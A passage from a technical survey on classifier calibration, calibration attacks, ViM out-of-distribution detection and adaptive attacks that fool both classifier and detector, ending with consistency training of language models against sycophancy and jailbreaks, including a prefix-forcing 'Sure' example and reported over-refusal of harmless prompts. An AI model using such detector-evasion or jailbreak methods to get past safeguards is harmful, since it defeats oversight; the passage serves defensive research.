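Even a label smoothing factor of 0.1, a common choice, nearly tripled the number of accepted errors. This matters in practice because many ImageNet training recipes include label smoothing by default, sometimes without mentioning it. Xia and colleagues found that many of the published networks with surprisingly poor abstention had been trained with it.

The cause is visible in the gradients. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit $k$ is the predicted probability minus the target. Smoothing changes only the target, so it changes the gradient by

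$$\alpha\Big(y_k - \frac1K\Big)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, smoothing adds 0.09 to the gradient of the largest logit when the prediction is right, which pushes that logit down. When the prediction is wrong, smoothing subtracts 0.01, which pushes the largest logit slightly up. Smoothing thus lowers confidence mainly where the network is right.

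This argument concerns training images, but the same pattern appeared on new images. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had larger top logits on its wrong answers than on its right ones, while the ordinary network showed little difference between the two.

The size of the top logit therefore contains information about errors that the softmax discards, and the proposed repair makes use of it. Instead of the largest probability, the system ranks predictions by

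$$\frac{\max_k z_k}{\big(\sum_k |z_k|^p\big)^{1/p}}$$

after subtracting the average logit. It chooses $p$ on held-out images. Unlike LogitNorm, this changes nothing in training. To see the effect, take $p=2$ and leave out the subtraction. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (7, 4, 3) give the same probabilities, but the first set scores 0.91 and the second 0.81, so the prediction with the larger top logit counts as less certain.

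Subtracting the average would cancel the difference in this small example. In the real networks, the average was already close to zero, and a few large positive logits dominated the score. The explanation is therefore approximate, but in the experiments the repair greatly improved abstention for smoothed networks and made little difference to ordinary ones. The new score isn't a probability, so it repairs the ranking of predictions but not their calibration.

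Smoothing also removes information that a student network could use. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes, so the logits no longer show that one cat looks more like a dog than another does. On handwritten digits, a smoothed teacher had a lower error rate than an unsmoothed one (0.59% against 0.67%), but the smoothed teacher's student had a higher error rate than the unsmoothed teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%).

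### Are robust networks better calibrated?

Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found this across many robust networks, and found that the networks' confidence could help reject wrong answers on clean and attacked images.

A less overconfident network can still be poorly calibrated. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, found calibration errors between 13.7% and 19.0% on clean images for three leading CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 5.2%, and one they adversarially trained themselves had 3.5%. Calibration therefore depends on the particular network, which fits the finding by Hesse and colleagues that robustness and calibration are not significantly correlated.

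A network that is robust to standard attacks can still have unreliable confidence under attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tested attacks that target the entropy of the prediction instead of its accuracy. Despite its apparent robustness to standard attacks, an adversarially trained network performed worse under these, probably because they exploited weaknesses in its calibration.

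### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker can do damage without changing a network's answer. If a system refers uncertain cases to people, lowering its confidence on correct answers could overwhelm them, and raising it on wrong answers would let errors through. Obadinma and colleagues built four attacks of this kind, all of which keep the predicted class the same:

- The underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the two largest probabilities.
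- The overconfidence attack raises the largest probability.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones.
- The random attack moves each confidence towards a randomly chosen value.

The third attack does the most damage when the network has a confidence of $1/K$ on every right answer and 1 on every wrong one, where $K$ is the number of classes. For a network with accuracy $a$, this gives a maximum ECE of $a(1-1/K) + (1-a) = 1 - a/K$, or about 99% for a CIFAR-100 network that is right 88.1% of the time.

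The real attacks, which queried the network without access to its weights, didn't reach that limit. One still raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 from 5.2% to 60.6%, and half the images needed no more than about 42 queries. The overconfidence attack raised the ECE only to 12.4%, because most of the network's answers were right, so high confidence in them was justified. The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector's AUROC fell from 100% on the ordinary version of the attack to 71.6% on the maximum miscalibration version.

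These are the calibration errors for several defences on CIFAR-100, before and after the maximum miscalibration attack:

| Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Compression scaling | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| Three RobustBench networks | 13.7% to 19.0% | 20.9% to 24.8% |

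Temperature scaling gave no protection, as expected, because it ignores how the logits respond to an attack. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by nine points. Compression scaling did well, but it works by moving low confidence scores into a higher range, on the assumption that the network is usually right. This hides the attack's effect on correct answers and would also hide real uncertainty.

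Obadinma and colleagues consider the RobustBench networks unsuitable for tasks that need good calibration, because their calibration errors are large even before an attack. That may be too pessimistic, since the attack added only 2 to 11 points to those errors and temperature scaling might remove much of the original miscalibration. These networks would be worth testing with temperature scaling.

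*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends these attacks from images to neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a payment network. The attacker knows the model's gradients but can change only the links that touch the target node, as a fraudster might by making extra transactions.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Low confidence can also serve as a defence if the system rejects the inputs that produce it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to be uncertain about attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. Half of each batch is clean, with the usual labels. For the other half, PGD looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the network most confident in any wrong class. The training target for the result is

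$$\tilde y = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac1K, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

This is label smoothing where the amount of smoothing depends on the size of the perturbation. With $\rho=10$ and ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget gives $\lambda=0.35$ and a target of 41% for the correct class. At half the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the target is almost uniform.

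At test time, the system rejects any image whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

They hoped this would protect against attacks that the network had not seen in training. Ordinary adversarial training requires a confident answer everywhere within the perturbation budget, and it isn't clear how such answers should extend beyond it. A uniform prediction extends more naturally. It also avoids a conflict when two images of different classes are so close that their budgets overlap, because the network no longer has to be confident in two different answers at once.

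The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 among images that pass the threshold. All three networks could reject images and were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.03.

| Test | Adversarial training, mixed images | TRADES | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 15.5% | 13.2% | 6.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (as in training) | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
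| $\ell_2$, 2 | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| $\ell_0$, 10 pixels | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |
| Natural corruption | 16.2% | 15.0% | 8.5% |

The method did much better on clean and corrupted images and against most unfamiliar attacks, but worse than both rivals against the attack it had trained on. The TRADES network had about ten times as many weights, which may explain part of its lead against that attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the method also did better against the attack used in training, with an error of 39.1% compared with 56.0% for adversarial training.

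The evaluation was unusually thorough for its time, combining seven attacks, most of which directly maximised confidence in a wrong class, and counting the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the best single attempt produced an error of 23.6% on the new network, while all 84 attempts together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the new network's larger gap as a sign that it is harder to attack. The gap could equally mean that stronger attacks would find more errors, since nearly uniform predictions leave little gradient for an attack to follow.

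An attacker may also only want the system to reject valid inputs. This should be easy, because the training teaches the network to lose confidence when someone alters an image. The error rates above don't count such rejections. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) makes the related criticism that this method and a similar one concentrate on overconfidence and often neglect underconfidence. Confidence-calibrated training therefore suits systems where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer and someone can deal with the rejected cases.

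## Virtual-logit Matching: detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence-calibrated training changes a network so that low confidence marks the inputs to reject. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) instead computes a separate score for how unfamiliar an input looks. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced it for ImageNet classifiers in *ViM* (2022). "Matching" here only means multiplying a number by a constant so that it is about as large as the logits. ViM does not change the classifier's weights or answers, so the same adversarial examples still fool the classifier.

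In the original tests, ViM detected unfamiliar photographs better on average than eight other methods. Later comparisons have been less favourable, and ViM almost completely failed to detect images altered with PGD.

### What the logits leave out

The last layer of a classifier computes logits by multiplying a list of numbers, called features, by weights and adding a bias for each class. Many networks have more features than classes, so different feature values can give exactly the same logits.

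Suppose a network's last layer receives four features. It copies the first three as the logits for cat, dog and fox, and ignores the fourth. Two images with features (5, 2, 1, 1.5) and (5, 2, 1, 4) both get the logits (5, 2, 1) and a 94% probability of "cat". If the fourth feature averages 2.5 on the training images and rarely exceeds 3, the second image is unusual, but no score that uses only the logits or probabilities can distinguish it from the first.

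The same thing can happen with real images. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that changed images drastically but changed their features only in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. The altered images no longer looked like anything in the training data, but the network's confidence stayed high.

A score based only on the features can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't use what the last layer has learned about the classes. ViM combines information from the features and the logits.

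### How ViM computes its score

Let $x$ be the features of an image and $l = W^\top x + b$ its logits. The procedure has five steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space to $o = -(W^\top)^+ b$, where $^+$ is the pseudoinverse. The logits then equal $W^\top(x-o)$ with no bias term. (With fewer features than classes, this generally holds only approximately.)
2. Collect the shifted features of 200,000 training images as the rows of a matrix $X$, and compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, which contains most of what the training features do. Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the rest.
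3. Put the remaining eigenvectors in a matrix $R$. The length of the part of the features that lies outside the principal subspace is the residual, $r(x) = \|R^\top(x-o)\|$.
4. Divide the average top logit on the training images by their average residual to get a constant $\alpha$.
5. Treat $\alpha\,r(x)$ as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class and read off its softmax probability:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_i e^{l_i} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

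The constant $\alpha$ is needed because the softmax exponentiates its inputs. If residuals were much smaller than the top logit, the virtual class would get a probability near zero for every image.

In the four-feature example, suppose the average top logit is 5 and the residual is the size of the fourth feature, which averages 2.5. Then $\alpha$ is 2. The first image has a residual of 1.5 and a virtual logit of 3. The exponentials of its real logits add up to 158.5, so its score is 20.1/(158.5 + 20.1), or about 0.11. The second image has a residual of 4 and a virtual logit of 8, so its score is 2,981/(158.5 + 2,981), or about 0.95. The classifier still labels both images "cat", but a system using ViM could reject the second.

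An image with the same logits and a residual of 2.5, which is average, would score 0.48, so the score is not the probability that an image is unfamiliar. Users therefore have to choose a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of normal images.

A simpler form gives the same ranking. Dividing the score by one minus itself leaves $e^{\alpha r(x)}/\sum_i e^{l_i}$, and the logarithm of that is

$$\alpha\,r(x) - \ln\sum_i e^{l_i}$$

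This difference rises whenever the ViM score rises, so it ranks images in the same order. Its second term is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is always a little larger than the top logit and is already the basis of an older detector called the energy score. For logits of (5, 2, 1) this term is 5.07, so the two images score −2.07 and 2.93. ViM therefore treats an image as unfamiliar if it has a large residual or if all its logits are small.

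Adding 10 to every logit of one image doesn't change its probabilities, but it lowers this form of the score by 10. Halving the logits on all images also halves $\alpha$, and therefore the virtual logit.

ViM takes very little computing time. Once the network had produced the features, Wang and colleagues scored 17,632 images in 1.49 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their version of the closest competitor, the Mahalanobis distance, took 2,135 seconds.

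### The original results

Wang and colleagues treated ImageNet as the familiar data and used four sets of unfamiliar images: varied photographs (OpenImage-O), textures, pictures of plants and animals (iNaturalist), and pictures selected because they fool detectors (ImageNet-O). The table gives AUROCs for BiT, a large convolutional network. The last column gives the average FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

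| Detector | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 84.16% | 79.80% | 87.92% | 57.12% | 77.25% | 77.83% |
| Energy | 84.77% | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 78.48% | 79.68% |
| KL Matching | 88.96% | 86.92% | 92.95% | 65.68% | 83.63% | 55.62% |
| Residual alone | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 84.14% | 56.23% |
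| Mahalanobis distance | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 86.62% | 53.34% |
| ViM | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 90.91% | 41.46% |

(KL Matching compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class. Like ViM, it involves no training. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much features usually vary in each direction.)

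ViM's average lead of 4.3 points is larger than its lead on any single dataset. The best competing detector on each dataset came within 2.6 points of ViM or beat it, but each competitor did badly on another dataset. The residual alone was excellent on textures and poor on iNaturalist, while KL Matching was the reverse. ViM beat the two scores it combines, the residual and the energy score, on all four datasets.

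Even so, Virtual-logit Matching missed 41% of unfamiliar images on average and 61.5% of those in ImageNet-O, so a system that relied on it to catch every unfamiliar input would often fail.

ViM came only third on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the images had small residuals, averaging 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures. An unfamiliar species of bird has similar features to the birds in ImageNet, so little of its feature vector lies outside the principal subspace. MOS, which retrains the network with classes arranged in groups, reached 98.15% on iNaturalist but only 60.62% on ImageNet-O.

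The lead was smaller on the other five networks:

| Network | ViM, AUROC | Best other AUROC | ViM, FPR95 | Lowest other FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 90.91% | 86.62% | 41.46% | 53.34% |
| RepVGG | 87.81% | 86.07% | 50.50% | 59.00% |
| ResNet-50d | 89.22% | 88.33% | 52.61% | 55.70% |
| Swin | 94.11% | 92.88% | 31.04% | 31.36% |
| ViT | 96.23% | 96.02% | 18.07% | 19.45% |
| DeiT | 85.25% | 85.03% | 69.95% | 63.92% |

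The first three are convolutional networks and the others are transformers. On ViT, ViM led the Mahalanobis distance by 0.2 points on average and was slightly behind it on iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. On DeiT, five of the eight competitors, including the plain softmax probability, had a lower FPR95 than ViM. The BiT figures that the paper's summary emphasises are therefore ViM's best case, although ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks.

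ViM needs little tuning. Its results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues varied $D$ over a wide range. When they multiplied $\alpha$ by factors from 0.2 to 3, a different value sometimes helped on one dataset, but the original value was best overall.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Detection scores depend heavily on the test images. Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O because the builders of older test sets had chosen images by label and so included some familiar ones. The "bubbly" textures, for instance, overlap with ImageNet's bubble class. For OpenImage-O, at least two people compared each candidate image with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely, and the set includes only images that they agreed belonged to none of them.

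Wang and colleagues also warn that a specialised detector can easily do well on a narrow test set. On BiT, the best detector beat the average one by 14.4 points on ImageNet-O and 10.5 on textures, but by only 5.6 on OpenImage-O. The OpenImage-O figure is probably a better guide to how much the choice of detector matters on varied images.

The ViT and Swin networks had trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, before they trained on ImageNet itself. *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) points out that ImageNet-O comes from that larger collection, also known as ImageNet-22k. The two networks' high scores on ImageNet-O therefore don't show that they can recognise when an image is unfamiliar.

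AUROC and FPR95 can also hide failures in systems that must first locate objects, such as those in self-driving cars. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that a network trained on driving scenes marked no objects in up to 59% of the images in one standard test set. A detector can only score objects that the network has marked, so an unknown animal that the network overlooks doesn't affect either metric. Some supposedly unfamiliar images also contained people, one of the familiar classes.

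### How training changes detection

ViM works on any trained classifier, but its performance depends on the features and logits that training produces. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors* with 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet using different recipes. The table shows FPR95 averaged over 21 detectors, including ViM, and eight sets of unfamiliar images.

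| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 42% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 41% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 77.55% | 53% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.62% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 63% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 48% |
| Adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 63.94% | 65% |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 54.55% | 73% |

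The most accurate network was among the worst at detection, letting through about 50% more unfamiliar images than the original recipe did. Adversarial training at large budgets harmed detection even more, which agrees with the fall in AUROC that PixMix reported. Anyone who combines a robust classifier with a detector like ViM should expect somewhat worse detection in exchange for the robustness.

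AugMix slightly improved both accuracy and detection, so higher accuracy does not always mean worse detection. Among networks at least as accurate as the original, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08. The type of recipe matters much more than the accuracy it reaches. Calibration error was also a poor guide to detection, with a correlation of −0.17 across all the networks.

The TorchVision 2 recipe combines label smoothing with MixUp, CutMix, stronger image changes and weight averaging. The experiments never isolate the effect of smoothing, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage it causes. MixUp and CutMix each did considerable harm without it. Smoothing may well add to the damage, because it makes confidence a worse guide to errors.

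When Krumpl and colleagues used the top logit alone to separate ImageNet from iNaturalist, the FPR95 rose from 30.62% with the original recipe to 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with the full TorchVision 2 recipe. The last three recipes push the top logits into a narrower range, where those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. They also make the features smaller and less varied. ViM's $\alpha$ can correct for a change in the average size of the logits or residuals, but it can't undo the overlap.

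No detector was best for every recipe. The combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone. The detectors with the best average ranks were SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy score, and GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. ViM was not in the top five. The comparison was slightly unfair to ViM because SCALE and several other detectors were tuned for each network on a sample that included unfamiliar images, while ViM had no settings to tune. However, GRAM ranked well without such tuning.

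*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-100. For convolutional networks, the energy score and the top logit did best on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. Newer scores based on the distance from features to class averages or decision boundaries became more competitive as the images became less like the training data. ViM and other scores based on residuals or reconstruction errors did best mainly on pretrained vision transformers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ViM and the plain residual formed the leading group on the most distant images.

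Their explanation is neural collapse, a pattern in which, late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point and the last layer's weights line up with those points. The convolutional networks were close to this state, but the transformers were not. Less collapsed features may contain more information that never reaches the logits, which would make a residual more useful. Collapse correlated significantly with the ranking of detectors, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe their account of the mechanism as exploratory.

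They also used measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of detectors that would suit a new network. The predictions worked well from one convolutional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For large classifiers, there is still no reliable way to choose a detector without testing it on unfamiliar images.

Wang and colleagues found that ViM's lead was largest on a convolutional network, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference probably comes from the datasets and the scores ViM was compared with, because several of the strongest scores for convolutional networks did not exist in 2022.

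Compressing a network can also weaken detection. Kuang and Wong reduced the precision of small vision transformers to 4 bits, as one might to run them on a phone, and used the softmax probability as the detector. On a measure based on precision and recall, two networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k lost 15.0 and 19.2 points, while their counterparts without that pretraining lost 9.5 and 12.0. They did not test ViM, but its inputs come from the same compressed layers, so it would need retesting after compression.

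### Are detectors measuring the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to this whole approach. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Scores based on logits or probabilities measure the network's uncertainty, and scores based on features measure whether the features are far from the usual ones. Li and colleagues argue that neither is the same as being unfamiliar, and that the mismatch causes errors no threshold can remove. In their view, hybrids of features and logits such as ViM don't solve the problem, and neither do larger networks, more data or training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

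The cat, dog and fox network can make both kinds of error. A wolf is unfamiliar to it but might get logits of (1, 6, 2) and a residual of 1.5, because it looks like a dog. Its score, in the logarithmic form, is 3 − 6.02 = −3.02, which is lower than the −2.07 of the ordinary cat photograph. A blurred photograph of a cat might get logits of (2, 1.5, 1) and an average residual of 2.5, for a score of 5 − 2.68 = 2.32. Any threshold low enough to reject the wolf also rejects both cat photographs.

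Results from Krumpl and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that some detectors measure more than the network's uncertainty. A detector that measured only uncertainty should struggle to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network misclassifies. The softmax probability largely does struggle, with an AUROC of 90.72% against correctly classified images but 67.70% against misclassified ones. The AUROC fell less for a score based on the nearest training features, from 89.13% to 83.96%, and barely changed for GRAM, from 89.67% to 89.66%.

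This doesn't help with the wolf, because a classifier learns whatever features separate its own classes, and nothing in its training ensures that those features separate a wolf from a dog. Li and colleagues are right that ViM's score is a stand-in for unfamiliarity. Though imperfect, it can still be useful, as the AUROCs above 90% show, but one has to test it on the kinds of unfamiliar input the system is likely to meet. Generative models are an alternative that tries to estimate directly how likely an input is, but Li and colleagues find that they have fundamental limitations of their own.

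### Detecting attacked images

A good detector could in principle serve as a defence by rejecting adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors in this role. They attacked only the classifier, then measured how well each detector separated the attacked images from clean ones. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. PGD and the one-step attack had a budget of 4/255. The patch attack could change a 60-by-60-pixel square without limit, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

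| Detector | PGD | PGD on a patch | One step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 4.08% | 22.21% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 10.64% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| ViM | 5.16% | 24.51% | 71.31% | 59.88% |
| Nearest training features | 55.74% | 48.40% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 89.98% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 50.99% | 73.33% | 65.11% |

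(The relative version subtracts the distance from the training data as a whole.)

Under PGD, ViM's AUROC was 5.16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In about 95% of random pairs of a clean and an attacked image, ViM rated the attacked image as more familiar. Its FPR95 was 100%, so the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images also accepted every attacked image.

This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, which makes the network extremely confident in a wrong class. Suppose an attack changes the cat photograph's logits to (2, 20, 1) and raises its residual from 1.5 to 4. The virtual logit rises from 3 to 8, but the log-sum-exp rises from 5.07 to 20, so the score falls from −2.07 to −12. The residual would have to reach almost 9 before the attacked image looked more suspicious than the original. The energy score's result of 0.12% supports this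 explanation, because that score is just the log-sum-exp.

Reversing ViM's score would not produce a usable defence, even though it would raise the AUROC of 5.16% to 94.84%. The reversed detector would accept the unfamiliar photographs that ViM was designed to reject, and its AUROC under the one-step attack would fall from 71.31% to 28.69%. Rejecting both unusually high and unusually low scores wouldn't work either, because an attacker could stop the attack once the wrong class led by an ordinary margin.

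ViM did somewhat better on small images, but its AUROC under PGD was still close to chance, at 56.83% on CIFAR-10 and 42.79% on CIFAR-100. The plain Mahalanobis distance scored about 84% on both.

The Mahalanobis results on ImageNet look impressive, and Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes them to the distance accounting for the covariance of the features. PGD apparently moves the features in directions where they normally vary little, and the distance weights such movements heavily. But the plain version did no better than guessing under the one-step attack and DeepFool. The relative version was more consistent, although it too did no better than guessing under the patch attack. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate, but consider these two partially successful.

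None of these attacks tried to fool the detector. A harder test gives the attacker both goals at once. Let $s$ be the logarithmic form of the ViM score, $\tau$ the threshold above which the system rejects an image, and $y$ the correct class. The attacker then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises

$$\max_{j\ne y} l_j(x+\delta) - l_y(x+\delta) - c\,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

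The first two terms measure how far the wrong class leads, and the last term, with weight $c$, penalises an image that the system would reject. PGD can follow the gradient of the whole expression because the residual and the logits change smoothly enough with the pixels. An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image and lower $s$ until the system accepts it.

Lorenz and colleagues place such adaptive attacks at the last of four levels in a proposed roadmap for testing detectors. They don't think resisting these attacks should be the ultimate goal of detectors designed for natural images, and they note that detecting adversarial examples is almost as hard as classifying them correctly. But for a detector meant as a defence, this is the test that matters. The 99.95% for the Mahalanobis distance was measured against an attack that ignores the detector, and the figure fell to 49.18% against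 DeepFool, which also ignores it.

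## Matching output distributions in language models

A language model is also a classifier. Given a text, it assigns a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It draws one token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each position in an answer therefore has its own output distribution, which training can match to a target. Researchers use this matching to make models ignore misleading prompts, to stop fine-tuning from undoing safety training, and to remove dangerous capabilities. Matching can also transfer unintended traits.

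### A sum over the text

Let $q$ be the model that supplies the target, reading the prompt $x$, and let $p_\theta$ be the model in training, reading the prompt $x'$. For an answer $y$, with $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x', y_{<t})\big)$$

The main uses differ in where the target comes from:

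| Use | Source of the target | What the trained model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | The same model before training, reading a plain request | The request with a misleading cue or wrapper |
| Safety constraint | The safe model before fine-tuning | The same prompt |
| Distillation after unlearning | A model that lost or never had a capability | The same text |
| Subliminal learning | A teacher with some trait, doing an unrelated task | The unrelated task |

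Many implementations never compute the KL divergence and simply train on answers that the target model wrote. Averaged over such answers, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x')\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big) + H(q)$$

where the distributions now range over whole answers. The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training on another model's text is a noisier form of matching.

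The choice of text matters because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole answers only if the preceding tokens come from the first distribution, here the target model's (*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, 2026). When they do, openings that the target model rarely produces contribute very little to the total.

Suppose a target model and a student both start their reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and behave identically after "Sorry". After "Sure", the target returns to a refusal with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.1. The divergence at that point is 1.76, but only 1% of answers begin with "Sure", so the divergence between whole answers is about 0.018. An attacker who can force the reply to begin with "Sure" still gets a harmful answer from the student nine times out of ten.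 Matching on noisy images had the same weakness.

### Consistency training

Details that shouldn't matter can change a model's answer. A model may agree with a wrong belief because the user mentioned it (sycophancy), or comply with a harmful request presented as role-play or in some other framing, even though it refuses the plain request (a jailbreak). If the model already responds well to the plain prompt, that response can serve as the target for the altered prompt.

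*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two consistency training methods. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues and matches outputs. The model answers the plain prompt and is then trained, for one pass through the data, to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

The second, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the internal activations that each layer passes to the next. With $h_{\theta,t,l}$ for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ for the initial weights, it minimises the average over tokens and layers of

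$$\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2$$

ACT uses only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because matching every position made the model behave erratically. It does not train on answers.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether activations were a sensible target. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, a prompt containing a user's wrong suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they replaced activations at only one layer, it resisted 65% of the time.

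The table shows how often each model resisted wrong suggestions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Resists: before | BCT | ACT | Jailbroken: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
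| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but output matching was far better against jailbreaks. It also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On one set of 105 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out the usual training examples that discourage needless refusals, so a developer could probably recover some of this loss by including them.

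The methods also changed the models' internals differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the activations for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, while activation matching barely lowered the output loss. A model can therefore give the same answer to two prompts through quite different internal computations. Using both methods on Gemini gave about the same result as output matching alone.

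The model that writes the target answers also matters. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on sycophancy data written by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With its own answers as targets, accuracy was 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, targets from the previous model generation sometimes did better than fresh ones and sometimes worse.

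Irpan and colleagues compare the designs of consistency training and adversarial training but do not compare the two methods experimentally. Consistency training uses wrappers prepared in advance, so it does not need to search for inputs that defeat the current model. Their tests included jailbreaks that the model had not seen in training, which is a fair check of generalisation. But experience with image classifiers suggests that an attack optimised against the trained model could succeed much more often than 2.9% of the time.

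*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) comes closer to a worst-case test, using an attack that searches over different ways of splitting the same text into tokens. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding this search to a jailbreak wrapper raised the success rate from 5.0% to 26.4% (with answers sampled at temperature 1). Consistency training with a KL loss reduced the combined attack's success rate to 10.2%, and training that matched representations at the last position reduced it to 4.6%. Matching internal states worked better here, the reverse of the result on Gemini, so neither kind of target is best against every attack.

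Newer methods bring consistency training closer to adversarial training or apply it to other threats:

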